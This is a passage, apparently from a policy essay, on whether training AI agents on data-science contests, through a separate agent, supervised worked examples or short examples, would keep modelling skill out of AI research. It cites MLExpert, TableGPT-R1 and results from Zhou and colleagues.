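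Building a separate agent just for modelling would be worse. Du and colleagues' MLExpert shows that training on contests can nearly double a fairly small agent's medal rate. But such an agent is still a language model that can write and run any code, so someone could use it to work on a language model's training script. A separate agent would not keep the skill out of AI research unless its developer controlled what the agent worked on.

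### Supervised examples

A developer could also show the agent worked examples (supervised learning) instead of letting it practise (reinforcement learning). This takes less computation, because the agent doesn't have to run experiments during training, but it may teach less. *TableGPT-R1* (2025) claims that supervised learning alone can't reliably prepare a model for table tasks that require running code repeatedly. However, Zhou and colleagues' models won medals in only one or two more contests out of 22 after reinforcement learning than after supervised learning.

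Examples also vary in how well they fit the rule's purpose. Recordings of whole contests would comply with its wording but, as MLExpert's training suggests, could still give an agent much of the skill the rule is meant to withhold.

Shorter examples could leave out most of the experimental routine, in which an agent tries 50 ideas and chooses among their scores. One might show how to turn postcodes into useful numbers, and another how to avoid using information that a lender would not have when someone applies for a loan. An agent trained on these examples could clean a table and pass it to an AutoML tool. Short examples would probably not fix the failures on medical scans, where agents had trouble carrying out the work even when given a winning method.
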